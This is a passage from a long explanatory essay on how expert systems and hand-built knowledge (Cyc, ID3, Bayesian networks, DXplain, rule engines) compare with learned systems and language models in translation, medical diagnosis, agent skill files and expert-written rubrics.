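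Haigh suggests that Cyc fell short partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. This explanation is weak because Lenat's team had given up on global consistency by 1995 and required consistency only within each context.

### Project Halo

Project Halo came closer to an independent test. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about science and explain its answers. His company Vulcan paid three teams to encode about 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course taught in American high schools. The teams came from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Their programs then answered exam questions the teams had not seen, and chemists marked the answers and the explanations.

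In results published in 2004, all three programs did about as well as the median human candidate, scoring roughly a 3 on the examination's five-point scale. Programs with hand-built knowledge could therefore solve problems in a school subject and show their working. But encoding the knowledge cost about $10,000 per page, so a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million.

Cycorp's program did not come out ahead, although the company had been collecting common sense for almost twenty years and its rivals had nothing comparable. This counts against the idea that a large store of general knowledge makes new subjects much easier to add. But it is only one test, and chemistry questions may not be the best way to detect the benefit, since many of them depend on formulas and calculations and few on common sense.

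### The Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, hoped to divide the work among everyone who published a web page, with each publisher describing only what it already knew. In the late 1990s he began to promote the Semantic Web, in which pages would contain statements for machines as well as text for people. A concert hall, for example, could give a concert's date in a standard format on its page, and a program could combine this with train times from another site. Each statement in RDF, the basic format, consists of a thing, a relation and another thing or value.

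Researchers on knowledge acquisition took up the idea early. By 2000, according to Gaines, they had set up an international working group and a journal for it. Cycorp also released a free subset of its knowledge base, OpenCyc, in the early 2000s and a version for the Semantic Web in 2008. It made an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but the game never got past its test version. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people were confusing the subset with the full system.

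The main difficulty was that publishers did the work and other people got most of the benefit. Publishers also used different terms for the same things, and someone had to match them up. In 2011 the large search engines agreed on a simple shared vocabulary, schema.org, and many sites adopted it because it could improve how they appeared in search results. Most of its labels state plain facts, such as prices and opening hours, and give a program few rules to reason with. The same formats also contributed to the knowledge graphs that companies use today.

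Meanwhile, the ordinary web made the plan less necessary. Gaines argued in 2000 that email and web pages already gave people access to a far more powerful "expert system" made up of other people. A specialist who wrote a clear page in English could help thousands of readers without learning a formal language.

### Too little effort, or too little return?

Lenat's 1985 plan for Cyc called for 150 person-years of work, but the project used about 2,000. In 1986, he raised his estimate to at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that, which was close to the amount of work done. He had expected about 250,000 rules to be enough, but Cyc ended up with about a hundred times as many.

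The 1985 prediction about new concepts per article can't be tested, because the team stopped working through articles. The rate at which the team entered assertions is a rough substitute. It was about 10,000 per person-year up to 1995, and Liu's totals give an average of 15,000 for the whole project. If a growing store of knowledge had made each addition easier, the rate should have risen many times over.

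These averages could hide a late improvement. The cost of an assertion seems to have fallen from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. But by then Cycorp was working mainly for commercial customers, and many of the additions were probably specific facts and written business rules, which are easier to enter than common sense. Even if the whole drop came from the size of the knowledge base, a sevenfold saving in thirty years is far less than we would expect from a machine that learns on its own.

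Lenat and colleagues foresaw one reason for this in 1985, when they warned that finding the right existing entry would become harder as the knowledge base grew. They hoped that better graphics would help, and considered helmet-mounted displays and a way of "helicoptering" around the knowledge. The thousands of contexts and special reasoning modules suggest that the difficulty did grow. People had more entries to copy from as the knowledge base expanded, but they also had more to search and keep consistent.

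Cyc's record fits poor returns better than a simple lack of effort, though defenders can reply that the project never got a fair trial. Its $200 million, spread over 40 years, was only $5 million a year. Cycorp also had to earn much of its money from customers, and Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of its funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go. Cyc may also have needed 100 million assertions, as Lenat thought in 2001, but this is hard to test because the threshold had already moved from 250,000 rules to 10 million facts and then to 100 million assertions.

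Cyc can also be defended without the forecast, on the grounds that its goal still matters. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), from Cycorp, argues that machine learning needs large amounts of data, finds correlations instead of causes, and can't explain its results. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) make a similar case against the language models of the time, whose answers were plausible but not always correct. Cyc could show each step of an argument and where each piece of knowledge came from. They proposed combining the two approaches. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus did not expect Cyc to replace language models, but thought that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done".

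This is a reasonable case for keeping explicit knowledge where people need to check the reasoning, but it doesn't support Lenat's original argument, which was about how a machine could learn to read. In 1995, Lenat used the sentences "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" to argue that statistics could not teach a machine to read. He reasoned that a program had to know the sizes of boxes and pens before it could tell a writing pen from an enclosure, so people had to supply that knowledge first. Language models now handle such sentences after training on ordinary text, without hand-written axioms.

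## What took over the tasks that expert systems were built for?

Programs that learn from examples took over much of the work, and some of the first came from the laboratories that had invented expert systems. DENDRAL needed rules about how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs the fragments. Chemists were slow to supply these rules, so in the early 1970s Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began building META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred them from molecules whose structure chemists already knew.

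META-DENDRAL first listed the bond breaks that could have produced each fragment. It then started from a very general rule, such as "any bond may break", and added details about the neighbouring atoms as long as they made the rule fit the evidence better. Finally, it checked the rules against fragments they wrongly predicted, and merged or dropped some of them. It inferred 33 rules from known examples. In 1976 the group published some of its results, on three families of steroids, in a chemistry journal. Chemists had to supply the program's starting assumptions, for example that double bonds rarely break.

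In a 1980 study of 15 soybean diseases, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois compared rules they drew from interviews with a plant pathologist with rules a program learned from 290 diseased plants. On 340 other plants, the learned rules ranked the right disease first in 97.6% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the pathologist's rules. They interviewed only one specialist, and better interviewing might have narrowed the gap.

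### Learning a rule from eight pumps

Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, thought specialists were much better at deciding cases than at stating rules, as John McDermott had found at DEC. In the late 1970s Michie set a chess endgame problem in a course at Stanford, and the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote a program called ID3 to solve it. ID3 turns a table of past cases into a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer.

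Suppose a factory has opened up eight pumps and recorded whether the bearing was worn.

| Pump | Noise | Temperature | Age | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noisy | hot | old | worn |
| 2 | noisy | hot | new | worn |
| 3 | noisy | hot | old | worn |
| 4 | noisy | cool | old | sound |
| 5 | quiet | hot | new | sound |
| 6 | quiet | hot | old | sound |
| 7 | quiet | cool | new | sound |
| 8 | noisy | hot | new | worn |

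ID3 looks for the question that best separates worn bearings from sound ones. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of worn bearings. Entropy is 1 when half the bearings are worn and 0 when all or none are.

1. The full set has four worn bearings and four sound ones, so its entropy is 1.
2. Asking about noise gives five noisy pumps (four worn, one sound), with an entropy of 0.72, and three quiet pumps, all sound, with an entropy of 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45. The question has removed 0.55.
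3. Asking about temperature gives six hot pumps (four worn, two sound) and two cool ones, both sound. The average is 0.69, so this question removes only 0.31. Age removes nothing, because half of the old pumps and half of the new ones have worn bearings.
4. ID3 therefore asks about noise first. The quiet pumps need no further question. Among the noisy ones, temperature separates the four worn bearings from the sound one.

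The resulting rule is that a bearing is worn if the pump is both noisy and hot. Nobody had to state this rule, and ID3 determined without help that age was irrelevant. But the exception for cool pumps is based on a single case, and a person still had to decide to record noise, temperature and age. Choosing what to record took Quinlan considerable work even in chess, where the rules are fully known.

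### Building times

Michie's followers sold programs based on ID3 to industry. Michie published a comparison of two hand-written expert systems with two induced from examples to show how much time the programs saved. The induced systems were GASOIL, which BP used to design equipment for separating oil and gas, and BMT, which configured fire protection for buildings.

| System | How people built it | Rules | Person-years to build | Person-years of maintenance a year |
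|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | By hand | 400 | 100 | not given |
| XCON | By hand | 8,000 | 180 | 30 |
| GASOIL | By induction | 2,800 | 1 | 0.1 |
| BMT | By induction | over 30,000 | 9 | 2 |

By these figures, induction produced about 3,000 rules per person-year, compared with 44 for XCON and four for MYCIN. The real advantage was smaller, because MYCIN's developers had to invent the method as well as write the rules, and McDermott wrote the first 750 rules of XCON by hand in less than a person-year. Measured against McDermott's pace, GASOIL was about four times as fast. A decision tree also repeats the same conditions along many branches, so its rule count overstates how much knowledge it contains. Michie also had a commercial interest as a founder of a company that sold induction software. Even so, a fourfold saving was more than most of the tools for interviewing specialists could offer.

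By 1987 the organisers of the AAAI conference were grouping papers on machine learning with papers on knowledge acquisition. Senator suggests they had recognised that collecting knowledge by hand was no longer enough.

### From rules to probabilities

Researchers also replaced rules with Bayesian networks for reasoning under uncertainty. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the theory in a 1988 book. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect things that influence each other, such as diseases and their symptoms, and each item has a table of probabilities.

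For each MYCIN rule, a specialist had to say how strongly a finding suggested a disease. In a Bayesian network, the specialist usually says how often each disease produces the finding, and the program calculates how likely each disease is given the finding, without needing a rule for it. Suppose 10% of patients with swollen lymph nodes have disease A and 90% have disease B, and that a certain kind of cell appears in 80% of A cases and 10% of B cases. Of 100 such patients, 8 will have A and the cell, and 9 will have B and the cell, so the probability that a patient with the cell has A is 8/17, or 47%.

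The arrows also handle overlapping evidence. If two findings nearly always occur together, the second adds little once a doctor has seen the first, but a program that treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice. An arrow between the findings lets the program account for their connection.

Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, put this into practice. David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz developed it at Stanford in the 1980s with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani. The program covered more than 60 diseases and about 100 findings. The first version used rules, and the group tried several other ways of handling uncertainty before settling on probabilities. The final network contained about 14,000 probabilities. The group spent 8 hours choosing the diseases and findings, 35 hours drawing the network's arrows and 40 hours estimating the probabilities, or about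 two working weeks in total. In a test on 53 cases, its diagnoses scored about 9 out of 10 on average, compared with about 8 for an earlier version that treated findings as independent.

A specialist still had to supply everything in Pathfinder except the reasoning. But a program can estimate a probability by counting cases, which it can't do with a rule of thumb. During the 1990s Heckerman and others developed methods for learning the probabilities, and then the arrows, from records. In 1998 Heckerman, Horvitz and two colleagues used a simple network of this kind to filter junk email. The filter learned which words to look for using messages that people had already sorted.

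### Translation

To build a language program by hand, people wrote a grammar and a dictionary. Systran, one of the main commercial translation programs from the 1970s onward, used large numbers of rules written by linguists. The approach worked best in narrow fields. From 1977, a program called METEO translated Canadian weather forecasts, which use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns.

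In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM, who had worked on speech recognition, tried to build a translation program without linguists. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f, which the program estimated from the parliamentary records. P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English at all. For "J'ai faim", the sentence "I have hunger" matches the French word for word, but "I am hungry" is so much more common in English that its product is higher.

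Professional translators in Ottawa supplied the program's knowledge, but no one interviewed them about how they translated. The program learned from a record of their work.

In DARPA's 1992 and 1993 evaluations, IBM's method produced more fluent English than Systran's hand-written rules but conveyed less of the original meaning. The rules lost their advantage when far more text and computing power became available. Google, which had been using Systran, introduced its own statistical system in 2006 and began replacing it with a neural network in 2016. In human ratings on several major language pairs, the neural network made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical system.

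Language models came out of this work. The IBM group called the part of its program that estimated P(e) the "language model", and it predicted each word from the two before it. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a kind of neural network that can use a much longer stretch of text, and tested it mainly on translation. Nearly all of today's large language models are based on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, came first in nine of eleven language pairs at the 2024 WMT competition, the main annual contest in machine translation.

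### Diagnosis before language models

Hand-built knowledge lasted much longer in diagnosis. INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, covered about 500 diseases of internal medicine. For each disease, physicians listed the findings and gave each one a score for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it.

In 1982 INTERNIST-I's developers tested it on 19 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each conference, an expert reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The 19 cases contained 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-I identified 25 of them, the doctors who had treated the patients identified 28, and the experts identified 35.

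DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, dates from 1984 and is still in use. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues report in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025) that it covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points connecting them. A doctor enters findings from a fixed vocabulary, and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases with the evidence for each.

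Feldman and colleagues compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, using the versions available in early 2024. They tested them on 36 difficult cases based on real patients, which three medical centres had prepared more than twenty years earlier. As far as the researchers knew, the cases had never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each program ranked 25 possible diagnoses for each case, once with laboratory results and once without.

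| Cases (of 36) with the right diagnosis | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the top 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top 5, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| In the top 5, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

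DXplain found more of the diagnoses than the language models did, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Three physicians marked the findings in each case for DXplain, and two members of its team translated them into its vocabulary without knowing the diagnosis. The language models received the case descriptions without this preparation. DXplain's own laboratory conducted the study. The study is reasonable evidence that a hand-built system could still match general-purpose language models in early 2024, forty years after its development began.

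McDermott would have recognized the reasons for DXplain's misses. In one case, the disease's profile in the knowledge base was missing a finding. In another, a patient with a tear in the aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted how long the pain had lasted too heavily against the correct diagnosis. Someone would have to correct both entries by hand.

### Diagnosis with newer models

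Newer language models had overtaken the ones in that study before it came out in May 2025. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on cases from the same series of case conferences used to test INTERNIST-I. It gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of 70 cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. A gain that large would have been enough to beat DXplain on the 36 cases, though the two studies used different cases and scoring.

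The same study also tested the later o1 model and two experienced physicians on records from a Boston emergency department. Each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in a patient's stay. Other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. In the version published in Science in April 2026, as summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, the model was right or nearly right at the first assessment in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026).

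In both tests, the model received its information without having to ask for it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 case conferences into exercises that begin with only two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model then has to request each fact or medical test from another program, which has the full case and provides only what is requested. Each test adds to the total cost.

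| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions from Microsoft that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost and a fifth checks for mistakes. Eric Horvitz, who had helped develop Pathfinder, was one of the researchers.

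The physicians' 20% score overstates the gap in practice, since generalists would normally look things up or call a specialist. According to a report on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), physicians who could consult references scored about 36% in the results Microsoft released in October 2026, against about 83% for MAI-DxO. In one case it describes, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruising and bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders. With MAI-DxO, the model linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach operation and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

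*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaBot, a system that searches medical literature and writes a full discussion of a case. Five physicians read its discussions alongside those that experts had written for a medical journal. The physicians correctly identified whether CaBot or an expert had written a discussion in only 16 of 62 trials, and on average they rated CaBot's discussions higher.

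CaBot did less well on 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. Working from referral letters, it named the right broad category of disease in 69% of cases, but some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot got the category right in 38% and the specific disease or gene in 31%. It also did worse on heart and X-ray images than on text.

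Other researchers found that language models are weak at weighing alternative diagnoses. A Mass General Brigham study from April 2026 tested 21 models on 29 standard cases (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*). The models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time (TechTarget, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*). *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap on 20 complex blood cancer cases, where 32 models averaged 67% for diagnosis but only 44% for reasoning about the alternatives. The best overall score was 68%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

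These results seem to conflict with the emergency department study, in which the model's lead over doctors was largest when information was scarcest, but the standards were different. The Boston researchers compared the model with physicians doing the same task, while the Mass General Brigham evaluators marked answers against a medical manual. A model can fall well short of a manual and still do better than a doctor at the start of a case. There is strong evidence that language models have surpassed both the hand-built systems and most doctors on written cases. There is much less evidence about whether patients do better when doctors use language models, and Brodeur's group called for clinical trials.

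### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation for this kind of replacement is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and error. Sutton argued that general methods which use computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a much larger scale. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers find it satisfying to build in their own understanding, and so keep doing it.

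In 1993, hand-written translation rules could still compete with systems that learned from data, but they fell behind once more text and computing power became available. The same happened in diagnosis, though it took longer.

Sutton's argument fits the early history of rule induction less well. META-DENDRAL and ID3 needed little computing power by later standards, and the soybean program beat a specialist's rules in 1980 with 290 examples. These programs had a better source of knowledge because they learned from decided cases, which specialists produced anyway in their work. This gave them an advantage even before computers became powerful enough for his argument to apply.

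Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied to Sutton within days that people still put a lot of their own knowledge into learning systems. The networks that transformed computer vision, for example, can recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because a person designed them that way. Brooks also objected to how much energy learning systems use, and doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. He was right about design, but that is a weak argument for expert systems. People can design a network once for all pictures, while a knowledge engineer had to start again for each new subject.

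Another objection is that language models contain a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. Senator describes them as one more way of capturing knowledge, after writing it by hand and learning it from data. On this view, Feigenbaum was right that a program's competence comes from its knowledge, and his only mistake was about how to supply it. Sutton made a similar point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doubted that language models were a good example of the bitter lesson, since they depend on human text and might lose to systems that learn from their own experience.

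MAI-DxO's five roles are human ideas about how to diagnose well, so its results help show whether built-in expertise still adds anything. Nori and colleagues found that the roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, but by at most 7 points for o3, which was already strong. Sutton would predict this smaller gain if better models need less guidance. Even so, the cheaper setting cut o3's costs by about 70% without reducing accuracy, and the scurvy case suggests that GPT-5 could still benefit from someone arguing against its first idea.

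### What the builders wanted, and when it arrived

Language models have achieved several of the goals researchers set for hand-built knowledge. The dates below are approximate because no single test establishes when a program can converse or read.

| Aim | When people were pursuing it | When learned systems met it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation in ordinary language | Fifth Generation project, from about 1982 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 40 years |
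| Diagnosing hard written cases across internal medicine as well as experts | INTERNIST-I, tested in 1982 | o1-preview and CaBot, 2024–2025 | 42–43 years |
| Learning general knowledge by reading | Cyc, plan of 1985 | GPT-3, 2020 | 35 years |
| Using knowledge from many fields in one system | The "high road" of Bobrow and colleagues, 1986 | GPT-4, 2023 | 37 years |

Computers became able to hold conversations thirty years after the Fifth Generation project's 1992 deadline, using a different method from the project's. The table omits XCON's task, product configuration, because learning from data did not take it over. Companies still configure complex products largely with rules and constraints that people write.

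Explanation is harder to judge. MYCIN could list the rules it had used. Feldman and colleagues complain that language models typically fail to give the reasoning behind their answers, can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes invent facts. Newer models do write out their reasoning, and the physicians who compared CaBot with the journal's experts preferred CaBot's justifications. But a convincing justification may not describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could find the rule responsible and ask someone to change it. CaBot has no such rule to correct, though a doctor can check the articles it cites.

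## Where does hand-built knowledge survive, and has it come back?

Product configuration still runs on hand-written rules, and banks, tax offices and hospitals also depend on knowledge that people wrote in. So whether the method has returned depends on what counts as a return.

Hand-built knowledge would be central to AI again if the most capable systems got their abilities mainly from knowledge that people wrote into them, and if adding more were the main way to improve them. Both conditions were true around 1980 of the best expert systems, such as MYCIN and R1, which gained abilities as their developers added rules. A program can be useful and profitable without meeting either condition.

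### Rule engines and tax software

The closest descendants of the 1980s shells are business rule engines, which apply a company's policies to cases such as loan applications and insurance claims. According to a consultant's guide from BizRules, people used to call these products expert systems. One of them came from ILOG, a French company founded in 1987 whose first product was written in Lisp. IBM bought ILOG in 2009 and still sells the engine. Another, Blaze Advisor, which the credit-scoring company FICO sells to banks, descends from a shell made by the 1980s company Neuron Data. According to its documentation, the idea behind Drools, a free rule engine from JBoss, goes back to EMYCIN.

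The newer engines worked better with other software. In ADTmag's *Business rules are back* (2002), a representative of the vendor Corticon recalled that expert systems "weren't friendly to integrate with databases and existing systems". By then vendors were writing engines for Java and the web, and hoped that managers would change rules themselves instead of waiting for programmers.

Tax software is probably the most widely used survivor. Tens of millions of Americans now use TurboTax each year. At another session of the 2018 reunion, Edward Feigenbaum said that when he wrote about TurboTax in the 1980s, it was the most widely distributed expert system ever (Computer History Museum, 2020). He had not looked inside a recent version, but he guessed that it was still "the same old rule-based system", because tax does not lend itself to pattern recognition. In France, public services use OpenFisca,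 a free rule engine, to estimate which benefits a household can claim.

Fields such as lending and tax suit hand-written rules because a bank or parliament has already decided the rules and written them down, so nobody has to draw them out of a specialist. A program that estimated a tax threshold from past cases would be wrong as soon as the law changed. People still have to update the rules after every budget, but a tax software company can spread that cost over millions of customers, which DEC could not do with XCON.

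### Medicine and knowledge graphs

Besides diagnostic programs such as DXplain, medicine uses many small sets of rules. Hospital record systems check prescriptions against lists of drug interactions that pharmacists keep up to date. Hospitals can also write their own alerts in the Arden Syntax, a standard format since the late 1980s, in which each module makes one decision. A module might run whenever the laboratory reports a low potassium level, check whether the patient takes digoxin (a heart drug that low potassium makes more dangerous) and, if so, warn the doctor.

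Many of these alerts are unhelpful. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. One reason is that the rules, like R1's, are missing conditions. An alert may appear even when a doctor has deliberately chosen a risky combination and is already monitoring the patient.

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for coding medical records, with more than 350,000 concepts. Editors define many of them in formal logic. They define viral pneumonia, for example, as pneumonia caused by a virus, and from this a program can work out that it is also an infectious disease of the lung. Like the C-Classic language that AT&T used for PROSE, the logic has no general "or" or "not", which keeps such inferences fast. SNOMED CT helps hospital computers exchange and search records, but it contains few of the rules a doctor would need to reach a diagnosis.

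Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, are much larger. Google said in 2020 that its graph held 500 billion facts about five billion things. At the Cyc staff's rate of about 15,000 assertions per person-year, entering these by hand would have taken 33 million person-years. People designed the graph's categories, but Google's programs collected most of the facts from databases and web pages.

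### Absorbed into ordinary software

According to Senator, expert-system techniques became parts of more widely used technologies. Oracle's database, for example, gained rule processing as a feature. Senator thinks stand-alone expert systems were a dead end because the database is the core of most large companies' computing. Several employees may change the same airline reservation over a few days, so a reasoning program is of little use unless it works with the shared record.

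Reid Smith had a similar impression after 30 years on the programme committee of the IAAI conference. He told the Computer History Museum that authors had stopped writing about expert systems because "everybody does it", much as nobody mentions writing a program in Fortran. People in the industry told Phillips that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded.

Some applications changed method instead. Peter Hart described a program that helped call-centre staff at the copier company Ricoh diagnose faults. It took about one and a half people a year or two to build, and the staff used it for ten years. Brad Allen of Inference pointed out that an engineer would now use a search engine for such a job. Absorption can therefore make hand-written rules look more common than they are, because a task that once used them may no longer do so.

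It also doesn't explain why expert systems spread so slowly in the first place. Feigenbaum (1993), in *Tiger in a Cage*, wrote that they sped up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred, yet companies' response had been "cautious, slow, and 'linear'" instead of exponential. He compared the technology to a caged tiger and said nobody yet understood what the bars were made of. He suggested that the cause might be a flaw that did not show in the best systems, or some special difficulty in getting companies to adopt them, but did not choose between the two. He also did not mention the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck he had named in 1980. His evidence came from successful applications, where the difficulty of acquiring the knowledge had evidently been manageable.

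### Rules alongside neural networks

Several pioneers at the 2018 reunion expected hand-written knowledge to return in combination with neural networks. Peter Friedland, a founder of IntelliCorp, called the Go program AlphaGo a victory for knowledge combined with machine learning, but Allen noted that later versions had learned the game from scratch.

Feigenbaum's example was Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras for self-driving cars. He recalled its chief executive saying that cameras were not enough for safe driving, and that he had 600 people writing rules and planned to have 1,000. If Feigenbaum remembered the numbers correctly, 600 would be about ten times DEC's technical staff for expert systems. Other companies have since moved away from hand-written driving rules. Tesla said that version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced more than 300,000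 lines of code with a neural network trained on video.

### Knowledge graphs joined to language models

A language model lacks a company's private data and can get public facts wrong. One remedy is to let it look things up in a knowledge graph before it answers. In 2023 Juan Sequeda and two colleagues at data.world, a company that sells knowledge graphs, tested GPT-4 on questions about an insurance database. It answered about 17% correctly from the database alone and 54% with a knowledge graph. To build the graph, people had described what the tables meant and how they were related.

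The hand-written descriptions clearly helped GPT-4, which did poorly without them. But they covered only one database, and GPT-4 still had to interpret each question and write the query. Newer models may also need less help of this kind.

When the source is a collection of documents, a language model can build the graph itself, so nobody has to enter the facts one by one. In GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, the model reads the text, extracts people, places and the relations between them, and summarizes groups of related items. But the benefit is uncertain. *When to use Graphs in RAG*, a 2025 comparison, notes that such systems frequently do worse than ordinary text search on real tasks.

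### Skill files

Written instructions for AI agents look more like the old method. An agent is a language model that can run programs and edit files. A skill is a set of plain-English instructions for a certain kind of work, and may come with scripts and examples. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill, and opens the full instructions if they seem relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections.

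Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a language model and agent software on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. The skills came from people with experience in the field and were not allowed to contain the answers. They raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already learn a lot about programming from their training data.

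On three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before starting work.

| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with people's skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

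The agents sometimes wrote confident but wrong instructions, failed to open the files they had written, or spent effort they needed for the task on writing instead. These failures are the best recent evidence that people still have to supply some knowledge piece by piece.

The case for having people write an agent's skills was already weaker by autumn. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (May 2026), skills that an agent wrote for itself improved its results, though less than skills written by people did. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that self-written skills usually didn't help with financial tasks in a single attempt, but suggests they might if the agent could keep, test and correct them.

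Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave an agent that chance. It tried a skill on practice tasks, read the record of what went wrong and proposed a revision, which a separate reviewer could reject. In one task, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the agent traced a failure to one of its actions and wrote a script to fix it. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, agents passed 60.7% with skills written this way and 56.4% with skills written by people, a difference of three or four tasks. The comparison also favoured the agent, which could practise against an automatic checker, while the people had written their skills without the benchmark in mind. Even so, language models had gone from writing harmful instructions to roughly matching specialists within the year.

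Skill files can also leave out more than production rules could. McDermott had to state every condition under which R1 should install a power supply, whereas a skill's author can write "check that the units match" and rely on the model to know what units are. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some human-written skills covered things agents could already do, and that removing others made no difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, skills with at most three modules outperformed larger bundles.

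### Specialists who train and grade models

AI companies also pay specialists to write examples of good work and to grade models' answers. Mercor, which recruits these specialists, was offering lawyers up to $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that its network includes more than five million experts.

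Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site iFeng, which summarises The Information's account of a financial document. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of AI models, and about two-thirds of it, roughly $410 million, went to the specialists. That six-month sum is about twice Liu's estimate of what Cyc cost over 40 years.

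Much of this work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations about health. One criterion might give points for telling a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. Another language model marks the answers against these criteria. Developers can also use a rubric to train a model, by having it attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that score well.

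A large set of rubrics resembles a knowledge base, and HealthBench has about eight times as many criteria as XCON had rules in 1987. But the model does not consult the rubrics when it answers a patient. It has to learn from them how to respond to cases they don't cover, which an expert system could not do with its rules.

Models can learn a lot without such help. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, without first giving it examples of human reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The underlying model had already learned from large amounts of human text, but no specialist explained how to solve the problems. Language models have also begun to write rubrics. In 2025 researchers at Scale AI, another supplier of training data, had them draft criteria and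 found that this worked better when the model had a good reference answer.

### The Lean library

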